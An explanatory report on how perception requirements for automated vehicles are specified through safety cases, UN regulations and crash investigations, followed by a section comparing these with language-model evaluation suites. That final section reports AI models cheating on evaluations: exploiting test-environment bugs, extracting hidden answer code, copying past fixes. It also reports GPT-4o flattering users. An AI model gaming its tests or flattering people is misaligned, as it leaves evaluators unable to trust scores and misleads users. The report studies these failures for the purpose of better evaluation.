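Suppose the shuttle's detector has missed 10 of 10,000 people in dry daylight and none of 18 in rain at dusk. Its expected miss rate is 0.11% in daylight and 5% in rain at dusk, and the uncertainty of the second estimate is 500 times as high. Pooling the two records would give 0.11%, which wouldn't show how little anyone knows about rain at dusk. If 5% of all encounters happen in those conditions, the weighted rate is about 0.35%.

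When the vehicle's situation is uncertain, the method divides each result among the possible situations according to their probability. If the probability of rain is 70%, a correct detection counts as 0.7 of a success in rain and 0.3 in dry weather. Herd and colleagues applied the method to an object detector trained on Berkeley DeepDrive images, and report that it exposed weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single failure rate hid.

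The method assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation. This is false if, for example, the detector misses only people in grey coats and nobody recorded coat colour. Defining situations more narrowly would make the assumption more plausible but leave fewer observations in each. Herd and colleagues also consider a complete statistical model of a whole vehicle infeasible. They note that safety cases in industry combine numbers for some components with qualitative reasoning about the rest.

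### UL 4600 and the safety case

UL 4600 describes how developers can build such a combination. The third edition, from 2023, divides the safety case into claims, arguments and evidence, and sets no minimum detection rate or test distance. For example, "The detector finds pedestrians in time" is a claim, and a test report is evidence. The argument is the explanation of why the report supports the claim, including why the test images resemble the district's streets.

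The developer chooses the claims, so the main danger is that they leave out something important. UL 4600 counters this with long lists of prompts, including examples and known pitfalls. Developers must address some prompts in every safety case. They can set others aside if they explain why, and some are only suggestions. A prompt about unusual pedestrians reminds the shuttle's developer to consider people in wheelchairs and gives an assessor grounds to ask about them, though it doesn't define a pedestrian.

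The prompts come from past experience, so they can't cover a hazard that nobody has thought of. A developer could also answer each one with a plausible paragraph and little evidence. The standard therefore requires an independent assessment, and its value depends on whether the assessor looks for reasons the argument could be wrong.

### One branch for the shuttle's detector

Suppose the claim at the top of one branch is "The shuttle fails to brake for a visible pedestrian near its path at most once per 200,000 kilometres." The developer could divide this claim as follows. Safety engineers call the doubts in the last column defeaters.

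| Supporting claim | Surrogate and evidence | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle drives only in conditions that the tests cover | ODD, with tests of how the shuttle detects that it has left | The shuttle counts a crowd with the detector that misses half of it |
| Detection at 17.9 metres is early enough | Braking calculation for the whole vehicle | Wet leaves reduce braking to 3 m/s², so the shuttle needs 26.1 metres |
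| The detector finds 99.8% of people within 24 metres | Labelled test set | The labelling guide omits people behind glass |
| The shuttle handles the district's dangerous situations | Scenario library and coverage figures | The classes describe movement but not clothing |
| Simulated results apply to the real cameras | Paired tests in the simulator and on a track | The team ran every paired test in daylight |
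| Camera noise doesn't hide people | Robustness proofs for test images | Real noise at night exceeds the proven limit |
| Failures from unknown causes are rare enough | 600,000 kilometres of monitored driving | The developer retrained the detector halfway through |

The seven claims support the top claim only in combination, so an assessor has to look for doubts that affect several claims at once. For example, if the developer used the same labelling guide for the test set, the paired tests and the review of monitored driving, and that guide leaves out people behind glass, they will be missing from all three.

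Labelling more images under that guide wouldn't remove this defeater, but a reviewer could mark everyone visible in the bus shelters to measure how many people the labels omit. If the detector misses those people, the developer has to improve it, find them with another sensor, or show that the shuttle can stop in time once they step out.

After release, UL 4600 requires developers to track safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds tied to particular claims. For the second row, the shuttle could record its deceleration in every hard stop, and a value below 5 m/s² on a permitted surface would show that the braking calculation is wrong. For the third row, reviewers could check randomly selected video of 3,000 pedestrians a month. If the miss rate were 0.2%, they would find six misses in an average month and 15 or more in only about one month in 700. Finding 15 or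 more should therefore lead the developer to reopen the claim, even if nobody was hurt.

### The UN regulations of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two legal instruments that make a safety case part of vehicle regulation. One, UN Regulation No. 185, falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The other, which the website GlobalAutoRegs lists as Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, falls under a 1998 agreement that includes countries outside that approval system, such as the United States and China.

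The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force around 30 January 2027. Press accounts disagree about the timing, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected the rules to enter into force in roughly one month. The GTR has no comparable date. Countries that voted for it must start the process of putting it into their own law, and it doesn't bind manufacturers until a country has done so.

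The regulations have similar contents. The GTR proposal, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), and the account by UN News describe these main duties:

- The manufacturer runs an audited safety management system, a set of procedures for managing safety from development until the vehicle leaves service.
- It writes a safety case showing that the system can perform the whole driving task without unreasonable risk.
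- It tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and shows that each test environment is credible. A shuttle developer would have to justify using simulated pedestrians.
- It monitors vehicles in service and reports on their performance. Each vehicle also stores safety-relevant data.

The rules cover systems from SAE Level 3 upwards, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Level 3 systems drive the vehicle in some conditions but can prompt a person to take over. Regulation No. 185 applies to passenger and goods vehicles of all sizes and some light quadricycles, GlobalAutoRegs reports, so it would cover the shuttle.

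These accounts describe no separate perception requirement, such as a distance at which a vehicle must detect a pedestrian. According to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the co-chair of the drafting group explained in March that the rules rely more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes the central requirement, which applies to the whole vehicle, as freedom from unreasonable risk and performance at least at the level of a "competent and careful human driver".

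That driver is a stricter benchmark than the average driver in crash statistics, which include drunk and distracted people. Waymo has compared its software's ability to avoid collisions with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger. Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. A proposed amendment to the draft guidance, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes the driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would be expected to explain how they apply it, with no single approach presumed better than the others.

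Individual countries may add more detailed requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China told the drafting session in January that its national regulation would follow the GTR draft but add more detailed provisions. Without such additions, an authority could approve two shuttles whose developers require the detector to find pedestrians at different distances, provided each safety case justifies the distance it uses.

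## What fatal crashes showed about unwritten perception requirements

Developers write a safety case before anything has gone wrong. After a crash, investigators can find out which of its assumptions were false. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates selected crashes and publishes detailed reports. The NTSB can only make recommendations, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards and oversees recalls.

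A safety engineer can use an NTSB crash report, written to establish probable cause, to find a requirement that nobody had stated. To do this, the engineer works out what the sensors registered, how the software classified it, and what assumption the software then applied. The engineer can then ask whether a class list, ODD, scenario library or test could have exposed that assumption before the crash.

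### Tempe, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental automated driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the approach from the vehicle's records. The car was travelling at about 71 km/h.

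| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
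| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The sensors detected the pedestrian about 107 metres away, which was early enough. The software predicted her movement from the class it had assigned her and her previous positions. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded those positions and treated her as a new object. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. She was walking across the road the whole time, but no prediction put her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

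The software also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's speed if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, but it never classified this woman as one. It might therefore have passed a test in which an easily recognisable pedestrian crossed at the same spot.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and restricted how quickly it could build up. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software suppressed braking for one second to allow time to check for a false alarm or for the operator to take over. After that second, the car could not avoid the crash within those limits, so the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h.

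With the permitted build-up of braking, stopping from 71 km/h takes about 41 metres, a distance the car covered in 2.1 seconds. Software that correctly predicted the pedestrian's path 2.5 seconds before impact could have stopped the car without emergency braking. Even if braking had begun only 1.2 seconds before impact, decelerating at 7 m/s² with the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash would have reduced the impact speed to about 37 km/h.

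### Two missing sentences

Two requirements would have covered the prediction errors: "A change of class shall not erase an object's previous positions" and "A pedestrian may cross the road at any point." Engineers could have written both without defining a pedestrian in pixels, so only the classification was impossible to specify. The NTSB accepted that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system, but concluded that Uber should have anticipated such failures and added other safeguards.

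A test of detection alone would have missed the problem. If the shuttle's testers counted every reported obstacle as a success, they would record a detection at 107 metres in the Tempe crash, far beyond the shuttle's required 17.9 metres. Salay and Czarnecki's suggestion to require detection of obstacles instead of pedestrians wouldn't have helped either, because the software did detect an obstacle but predicted that it would stay out of the car's path.

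Several artefacts could have exposed the assumptions. The software's classes were vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other", and an assessor could have asked where a person pushing a bicycle belonged. Uber's operating limits allowed driving at up to 45 mph (72 km/h), by day or night, on city streets, including many where people cross without a crosswalk. Its test vehicles had already driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing in such places.

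The clearest warning was in Uber's own training course, which used motorised dummies on a closed track to teach operators to look out for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Uber left this situation out of the software's design, an omission that anyone could have found by comparing the design with the training scenarios.

The shuttle's developer can test for the same fault without collecting new images. Engineers would take a recording of someone crossing, randomly change the class assigned to the person from frame to frame, and replay it through the prediction software. The predicted path should hardly change, and the shuttle should still brake in time.

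Uber changed its software to keep an object's previous positions, consider that pedestrians might cross anywhere, and stop suppressing emergency braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the woman 88 metres away and avoided her. This result is encouraging, although the developers knew which case they had to solve.

Volvo's simulation is more informative because it varied the woman's walking speed and direction. Uber had switched off the SUV's standard emergency brake during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. With that brake active, the simulated car avoided her in 17 of 20 variations and slowed below 16 km/h in the other three. But Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the simulation tested braking more than perception.

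### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the car's perception, as the probable cause. It found that she was distracted by her phone, on which she was streaming a video. She looked down 34% of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent it.

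The Board also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors, and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture. Five months before the crash, Uber had begun testing with one operator per car instead of two. The other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

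These explanations can be true even if missing requirements also contributed to the crash. An attentive operator would probably have saved the woman despite the software's errors, and a company with better risk assessment would have been more likely to find those errors before the crash. The shuttle has no operator on board, so its developer has to rely more on finding missing requirements.

### Williston and the crossing truck

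On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit the trailer of a truck turning left across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. He was using Autopilot, a Level 2 system that steers and controls speed but relies on the driver to watch the road. The car was travelling at 119 km/h, and the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds before the crash. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the car's data contained no sign that it had detected the truck.

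Tesla had designed its emergency brake to respond to vehicles ahead in the same lane. This was normal at the time. NHTSA contacted a dozen manufacturers, and none said that its emergency braking systems up to model year 2016 were designed for vehicles crossing the car's path. An NHTSA research project that began in 2007 had a similar gap. It identified eight types of collision between vehicles but couldn't validate tests for two of them, a vehicle crossing straight ahead and a vehicle turning left across the car's path.

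NHTSA closed its investigation without finding a defect, because the systems had performed as designed. The specification was inadequate, as it was for the airbag that opened when the car hit a pothole.

Tesla's owner's manual said that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was intended for highways with entry and exit ramps and no cross traffic, which would have excluded this road. The car had the data to identify the type of road, but drivers could use Autopilot wherever it detected lane markings. The missing requirement was that Autopilot enforce its own operating domain. The NTSB recommended this to Tesla and five other manufacturers.

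Autopilot also had to monitor whether the driver was paying attention, which it did by measuring force on the steering wheel. It detected force for a total of 25 seconds during 37 minutes of use. The Board called this measure a "poor surrogate" for attention, since a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road. A better measure might have prevented the crash even if the car still couldn't recognise a crossing truck.

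### Why Delray Beach repeated Williston

Almost three years later, on 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot was travelling at 111 km/h when it hit a trailer crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida. The Tesla's driver also died. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* counts 34 side roads and driveways along five miles of this highway, so the road was outside the operating domain described in the owner's manual.

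This time investigators learned more about perception. Tesla told them that the camera system hadn't tracked the truck consistently, and that camera and radar had never agreed on an object. The emergency brake required that agreement, which prevents some unnecessary braking but can also keep the car from reacting when either sensor misses something. In any case, Tesla still hadn't designed the brake for crossing traffic.

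By then, crossing trucks were a known hazardous scenario in ISO 21448's terms. But after Williston, Tesla had mainly shortened the time before Autopilot reminded drivers to hold the wheel. At the speed of the Delray Beach crash, the first reminder would have come after about 25 seconds without hands on the wheel. The driver had switched on Autosteer only 9.9 seconds before impact, so the reminder couldn't have helped him.

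The other five manufacturers told the NTSB how they planned to monitor drivers better, but Tesla didn't formally respond. In a separate investigation, Tesla argued that ODD limits don't apply to a Level 2 system because the driver decides where to use it. NHTSA said it had no plans to develop a method for checking that manufacturers enforce their limits. The NTSB found that Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot and NHTSA's failure to develop such a method both contributed to the crash.

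Tesla's argument is consistent if the driver actually supervises the system. The NTSB objected that research shows people are poor at monitoring automation that seldom fails. The Board also put human errors first among the causes of both crashes. Each truck driver failed to give way, and each car driver was inattentive because he relied too much on Autopilot. Adding crossing trucks to a scenario library would have changed little, because Tesla already knew that its system couldn't handle them.

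### A person under the car

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. She was seriously injured but survived. In a recall notice the following month, Cruise said the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the taxi had moved out of traffic instead of staying where it was.

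Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, but only if nobody is under the vehicle. The unstated requirement was that a vehicle that has hit a person must not move until it has located that person. An ordinary pedestrian detection test covers people standing or walking at a distance, so a detector could pass without having to find someone beneath the bumper.

Scenario tests can miss this requirement because a collision normally decides the result. In the van scenario for the shuttle, the run fails as soon as the moving shuttle gets too close to the person, so testers have no reason to simulate the next ten seconds. The developer should let some failed runs continue and check that the shuttle stays still. The testers must also decide how the shuttle could detect someone underneath, perhaps with sensors low on the body, and what it should do when it can't determine whether someone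 is there.

### Stopped school buses

More recent investigations concern a rule already in the traffic code. In Texas, drivers must stop and remain stopped for a school bus displaying its stop signals. Waymo's driverless taxis have repeatedly driven past such buses.

In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street, stopped briefly near a school bus and drove past it while students were getting off (The Independent, *Waymo under investigation after report self-driving taxis didn't stop for school bus*, 2025). NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo updated its software in November and in December announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles for the fault.

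On 12 January 2026, after the update, another Waymo car approached a bus stopped in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped correctly and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

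In effect, the car relied on a remote assistant to label the scene while it was driving, and it immediately acted on the wrong label. The Board hasn't yet explained the assistant's mistake. Waymo could require the car to stay put whenever its own perception detects flashing lights or an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant says. But then a false detection could leave the car blocking the road, a problem remote assistance is supposed to solve. Testers could examine this trade-off by including wrong answers from the assistant in their scenarios.

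The software update doesn't seem to have solved the problem immediately. In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the update was adequate, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo installed it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

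Waymo says its cars safely pass thousands of school buses every week and do better than human drivers, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. It pointed out that human drivers in the Austin school district had committed more than 10,000 violations a year. There are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so a fair comparison would need the number of buses each group encountered.

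### A child near a school

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near her school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports Waymo's account that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 27 km/h to below 10 km/h before contact. Waymo used its own model to predict that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 23 km/h.

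If this account is correct, the car's perception worked, but a requirement about speed may have been missing. Assuming constant braking over the same distance, a car that started at 25 km/h would have stopped before reaching her. Children often run into the road outside a school, and a crossing guard and other children were nearby, so a careful driver might have slowed before seeing her. NHTSA is examining how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools during pick-up and drop-off.

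The NTSB has completed its investigations of the Williston, Tempe and Delray Beach crashes, each of which killed one person. Its investigation of the school bus incidents is still open. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Neither the bus incidents nor the Santa Monica collision killed anyone.

Other investigations concern driver-assistance systems in cars sold to the public. In 2024 the NTSB began investigating two fatal crashes, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, in which Fords using the company's hands-free system hit stationary cars. That October, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Stationary cars and low sun are both easy to name in a scenario library. An investigator would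 have to find out whether the manufacturer had tested such conditions and, if so, why drivers could still use the system in them.

### Turning a crash into a requirement

A missing requirement often looks more obvious after a crash than it did before, so it helps to check documents written beforehand. Uber's training course and NHTSA's list of collision types show that people had already identified the hazards at Tempe and Williston. Without such evidence, a reader can show that a requirement was missing but not that the developer should have thought of it.

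Readers of crash reports also depend on what the vehicle recorded. The log from the Tempe crash shows each time the system changed its classification. In the Williston crash, the images recovered from the car had no information about the crash, and investigators needed Tesla's own software to interpret the other data. They could establish that the car hadn't identified the truck as a hazard, but not what its camera had registered.

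Even with a complete record, several requirements can fit the same crash. After the Tempe crash, a developer could require the software to recognise people pushing bicycles, to keep every object's previous positions, or to brake for anything that moves towards the car's path. The first requirement wouldn't protect someone pushing a pram. The third would, but it would probably cause more unnecessary braking. The developer can't choose between them from the crash alone, and has to test each against other situations.

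Adding the crash to a scenario library is still worthwhile, because later software shouldn't repeat it. But the added scenario can be too narrow:

| Incident | Scenario added to the library | Similar case that remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | A woman pushes a bicycle across a road at night | A man pulls a suitcase across the road |
| Williston | A truck turns left across the highway in daylight | A truck crosses from a driveway before sunrise |
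| San Francisco | Another car throws a pedestrian into the vehicle's path | A passenger falls under the vehicle while getting off |
| Atlanta | The vehicle meets a school bus at a side street | The vehicle meets a bus coming the other way |

A library that contained only the original Williston or Atlanta incident would not have tested the cases that later occurred in Delray Beach and Austin. Developers may have tested those cases and still failed to solve the problem, but such a library couldn't have shown whether they had solved it.

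Testing software against a growing collection of past crashes also gives a misleading pass rate. Developers fix the software until it passes each test, so the rate approaches 100% even if most of Koopman's rare hazards are still missing from the collection.

Developers can at least check whether a repair works beyond the original crash. Suppose the shuttle fails to brake for a man pushing a pram, and an independent team writes 40 variations with different people, objects and lighting. The team gives 20 to the developers and keeps the other 20 secret. If the repaired software passes all 20 shared variations but only 13 of the secret ones, the repair is too narrow. If it passes all 20 secret ones, the team can be 95% confident that the software fails in fewer than 14% of such variations, provided the team chose them at random. This would still provide no evidence about school buses or people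 under the shuttle.

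## Evaluation suites as specifications for language models

A language model generates text or code in reply to a written request, called a prompt. Nobody can write down the acceptable replies to every possible prompt, so its developers, like the makers of a pedestrian detector, lack a complete specification. Their main substitute is an evaluation suite, a set of prompts with a grader for each. The grader may be a check against a stored answer, a program that tests the output, another model or a person.

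If a developer trains ten versions of a model, runs the suite on each and releases the one with the highest score, behaviour that no grader scores does not affect the choice. The suite has then become the working definition of good behaviour, regardless of what the developer has written about it elsewhere.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some "phenomenon". For the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning and the task is to solve grade-school word problems. The metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the stored one, so a model that reasons badly but arrives at the right number gets full marks.

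### How far the comparison with driving goes

| Driving | Language model | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | Intended use | The developer can't keep users within it |
| Scenario | Test item | Nobody has a list of parameters that generates all the relevant tasks |
| Label | Stored answer, unit test or other grader | One request can have countless correct replies |

A dispatcher can cancel the shuttle when snow is forecast, but the developer of a language model meant for office work can't stop people from asking it about their marriages. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, "across every culture and context".

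Test items for language models are harder to choose systematically than traffic scenarios. Engineers can describe the van scenario by a speed, a gap and a time of day, then sample from the ranges, but programming tasks have no such set of parameters. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, wrote in January that it had updated its pool of tasks without rigid selection criteria, and that it had learned from the work how important it is to define the distribution of tasks being measured.

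The third row matters most for coding. A unit test is a short program that runs some code and checks the result. To grade fairly, a set of unit tests has to accept every correct program and reject every incorrect one, so it is much more like a specification than a box around a pedestrian is. It can still reject correct programs or accept incorrect ones.

### What "fixed" means in SWE-bench

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works. Each problem comes from a real issue, such as a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the project's developers resolved it. After the model has edited the code, the grader runs two groups of tests that the model hasn't seen:

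- tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed
- tests that passed before and should still pass, to check that the repair hasn't broken anything else.

The model gets credit only if its code passes all the tests that came with the developers' own fix, so those tests define what counts as fixing the bug. The developers were checking their own change and had no reason to allow for other ways of making it.

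OpenAI knew that some of the tests in SWE-bench were unfair. It had three experts review each of 1,699 problems, and in 2024 it released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%. OpenAI then had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in at least 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these the tests required a particular implementation, in 26 they checked for functions that the problem description didn't mention, and 7 had other faults.

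The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, which are more likely to have faulty tests. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 16.4% of the benchmark would be faulty, and a model that solved every sound problem and no faulty one would score 83.6%. That is less than three points above the best score at the time, so the benchmark had almost no room left to measure improvement in honest problem-solving.

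### Correct repairs that fail

In one of the faulty problems, pylint-4551, a user reports that a tool for drawing diagrams of Python code ignores type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The user wants the diagram to show `a : String` for a variable declared as text.

Suppose a model adds this feature in a new function called `read_type_hint`, and the diagrams come out right. The test file begins by importing `get_annotation`, the name the project's developers chose, which appears nowhere in the problem description. Python can't find that function, so it stops with an error before running any of the tests in the file, and the model gets no credit for a working repair.

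In another problem, sympy-18199, a function looks for solutions of xⁿ = a mod p, meaning numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. According to the problem description, the function misses the solution x = 0 when p divides a. The project's developers had fixed this along with two other issues, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI reports that models often fixed the described error but failed the tests for the other two.

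A model can still pass such tests if its training data contained the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the statement that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. When OpenAI probed three models from different companies, each reproduced details of some original problems or fixes, in places word for word. A test that rejects good fixes therefore gives an advantage to models that have memorized the original fix.

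OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken.

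If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least 75 broken ones. Weak tests can explain some of these passes, because the engineers considered them the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and an incomplete repair can pass a weak test. Other passes may have come from copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

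The 30% is uncertain, since nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole set, which found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The two estimates are compatible, because a task with weak tests counts as broken but is easy to solve.

Weak tests are the greater danger when someone intends to use the code. Researchers at Northwestern University gave AI agents 112 real security bugs to fix, as Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports. Many benchmarks count such a bug as fixed if the input that used to crash the program no longer does. By that rule, the newest model they tested succeeded about 90% of the time, but it passed the project maintainers' own tests only about 61% of the time. For a bug in PHP, one kind of patch rejected unusual inputs, including some that PHP is supposed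 to handle. The stricter rule also failed one correct fix, because the agent had written its own test and that test clashed with the maintainers' file.

### The flattering update

A faulty grader produces failures that someone can inspect, but a missing grader leaves no such evidence. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model had passed its review.

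OpenAI's standard evaluations, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good, as did a trial of the new version with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no release evaluation measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI relied on the favourable results and released the new version despite the testers' unease.

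OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy at the time. The company had no test to check whether its model met this requirement, and the model violated it.

The user trial was also a weak check because the model had been trained on the kind of feedback such trials measure. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes contributed to the flattery because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The model then did well in the trial. The same circularity arises when a detector's training and test sets are labelled from the same guide.

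OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy, now a known problem, before releases. It also committed to blocking launches based on testers' judgement, even when the metrics look good. The second change is probably more valuable, because testers can notice problems that nobody has written an evaluation for.

### The scoring rule is part of the specification

Even with fixed prompts and tests, the developer has to decide what counts as success. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. To estimate it, METR runs a model on over 100 programming tasks, fits a curve to the model's success rate at different task lengths, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

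In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested the same way. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

Suppose a model attempts ten eight-hour tasks, solves five, cheats on three and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, it succeeds half the time and its horizon is about eight hours. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds 80% of the time, and the curve must cross 50% at some longer task. If METR discards the three runs, the rate is five out of seven, or 71%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the three rules gave these results:

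| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model's runs were the same in every row, yet the largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that METR's tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so 270 hours is an extrapolation far beyond them. Discarding the cheating runs leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

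Its usual rule is the most sensible one for deciding whether to trust the model with real work, because an employer who asks for a program doesn't want the model to cheat. The rule may still underestimate what the model could do, since a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. A reader who sees only "11.3 hours" can't tell which of these the figure measures.

Rules about partial credit have a similar effect. Arab48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026) reports on a November coding test by researchers from Alibaba and Asian universities, with 273 tasks and 2,331 hidden criteria. GPT-6 Astra, the best of ten models, met 69.9% of a task's criteria on average but all of them in only 26.4% of tasks. The lower figure is closer to what someone who needs finished software would experience. If the model met each criterion independently at the average rate, it would complete a task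 with the average 8.5 criteria only about 5% of the time. Its failures must therefore cluster in certain tasks, much as a detector's misses cluster on certain people.

### Do benchmarks measure what they name?

Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of the papers, 78% defined the phenomenon they claimed to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, a typical example being "harmlessness". Only 53% offered evidence of their benchmark's construct validity.

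Benchmark developers often chose test items for convenience. About 12% of the benchmarks used only readily available data, and another 27% relied on it in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and therefore uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will do with large ones. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. SWE-bench shows that real tasks aren't enough, because its graders were wrong even though its issues were genuine.

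Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. On a benchmark of 500 problems, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so a lead of one or two points may be due to chance. The review's own percentages are also approximate, because agreement between two experts coding the same paper was only moderate.

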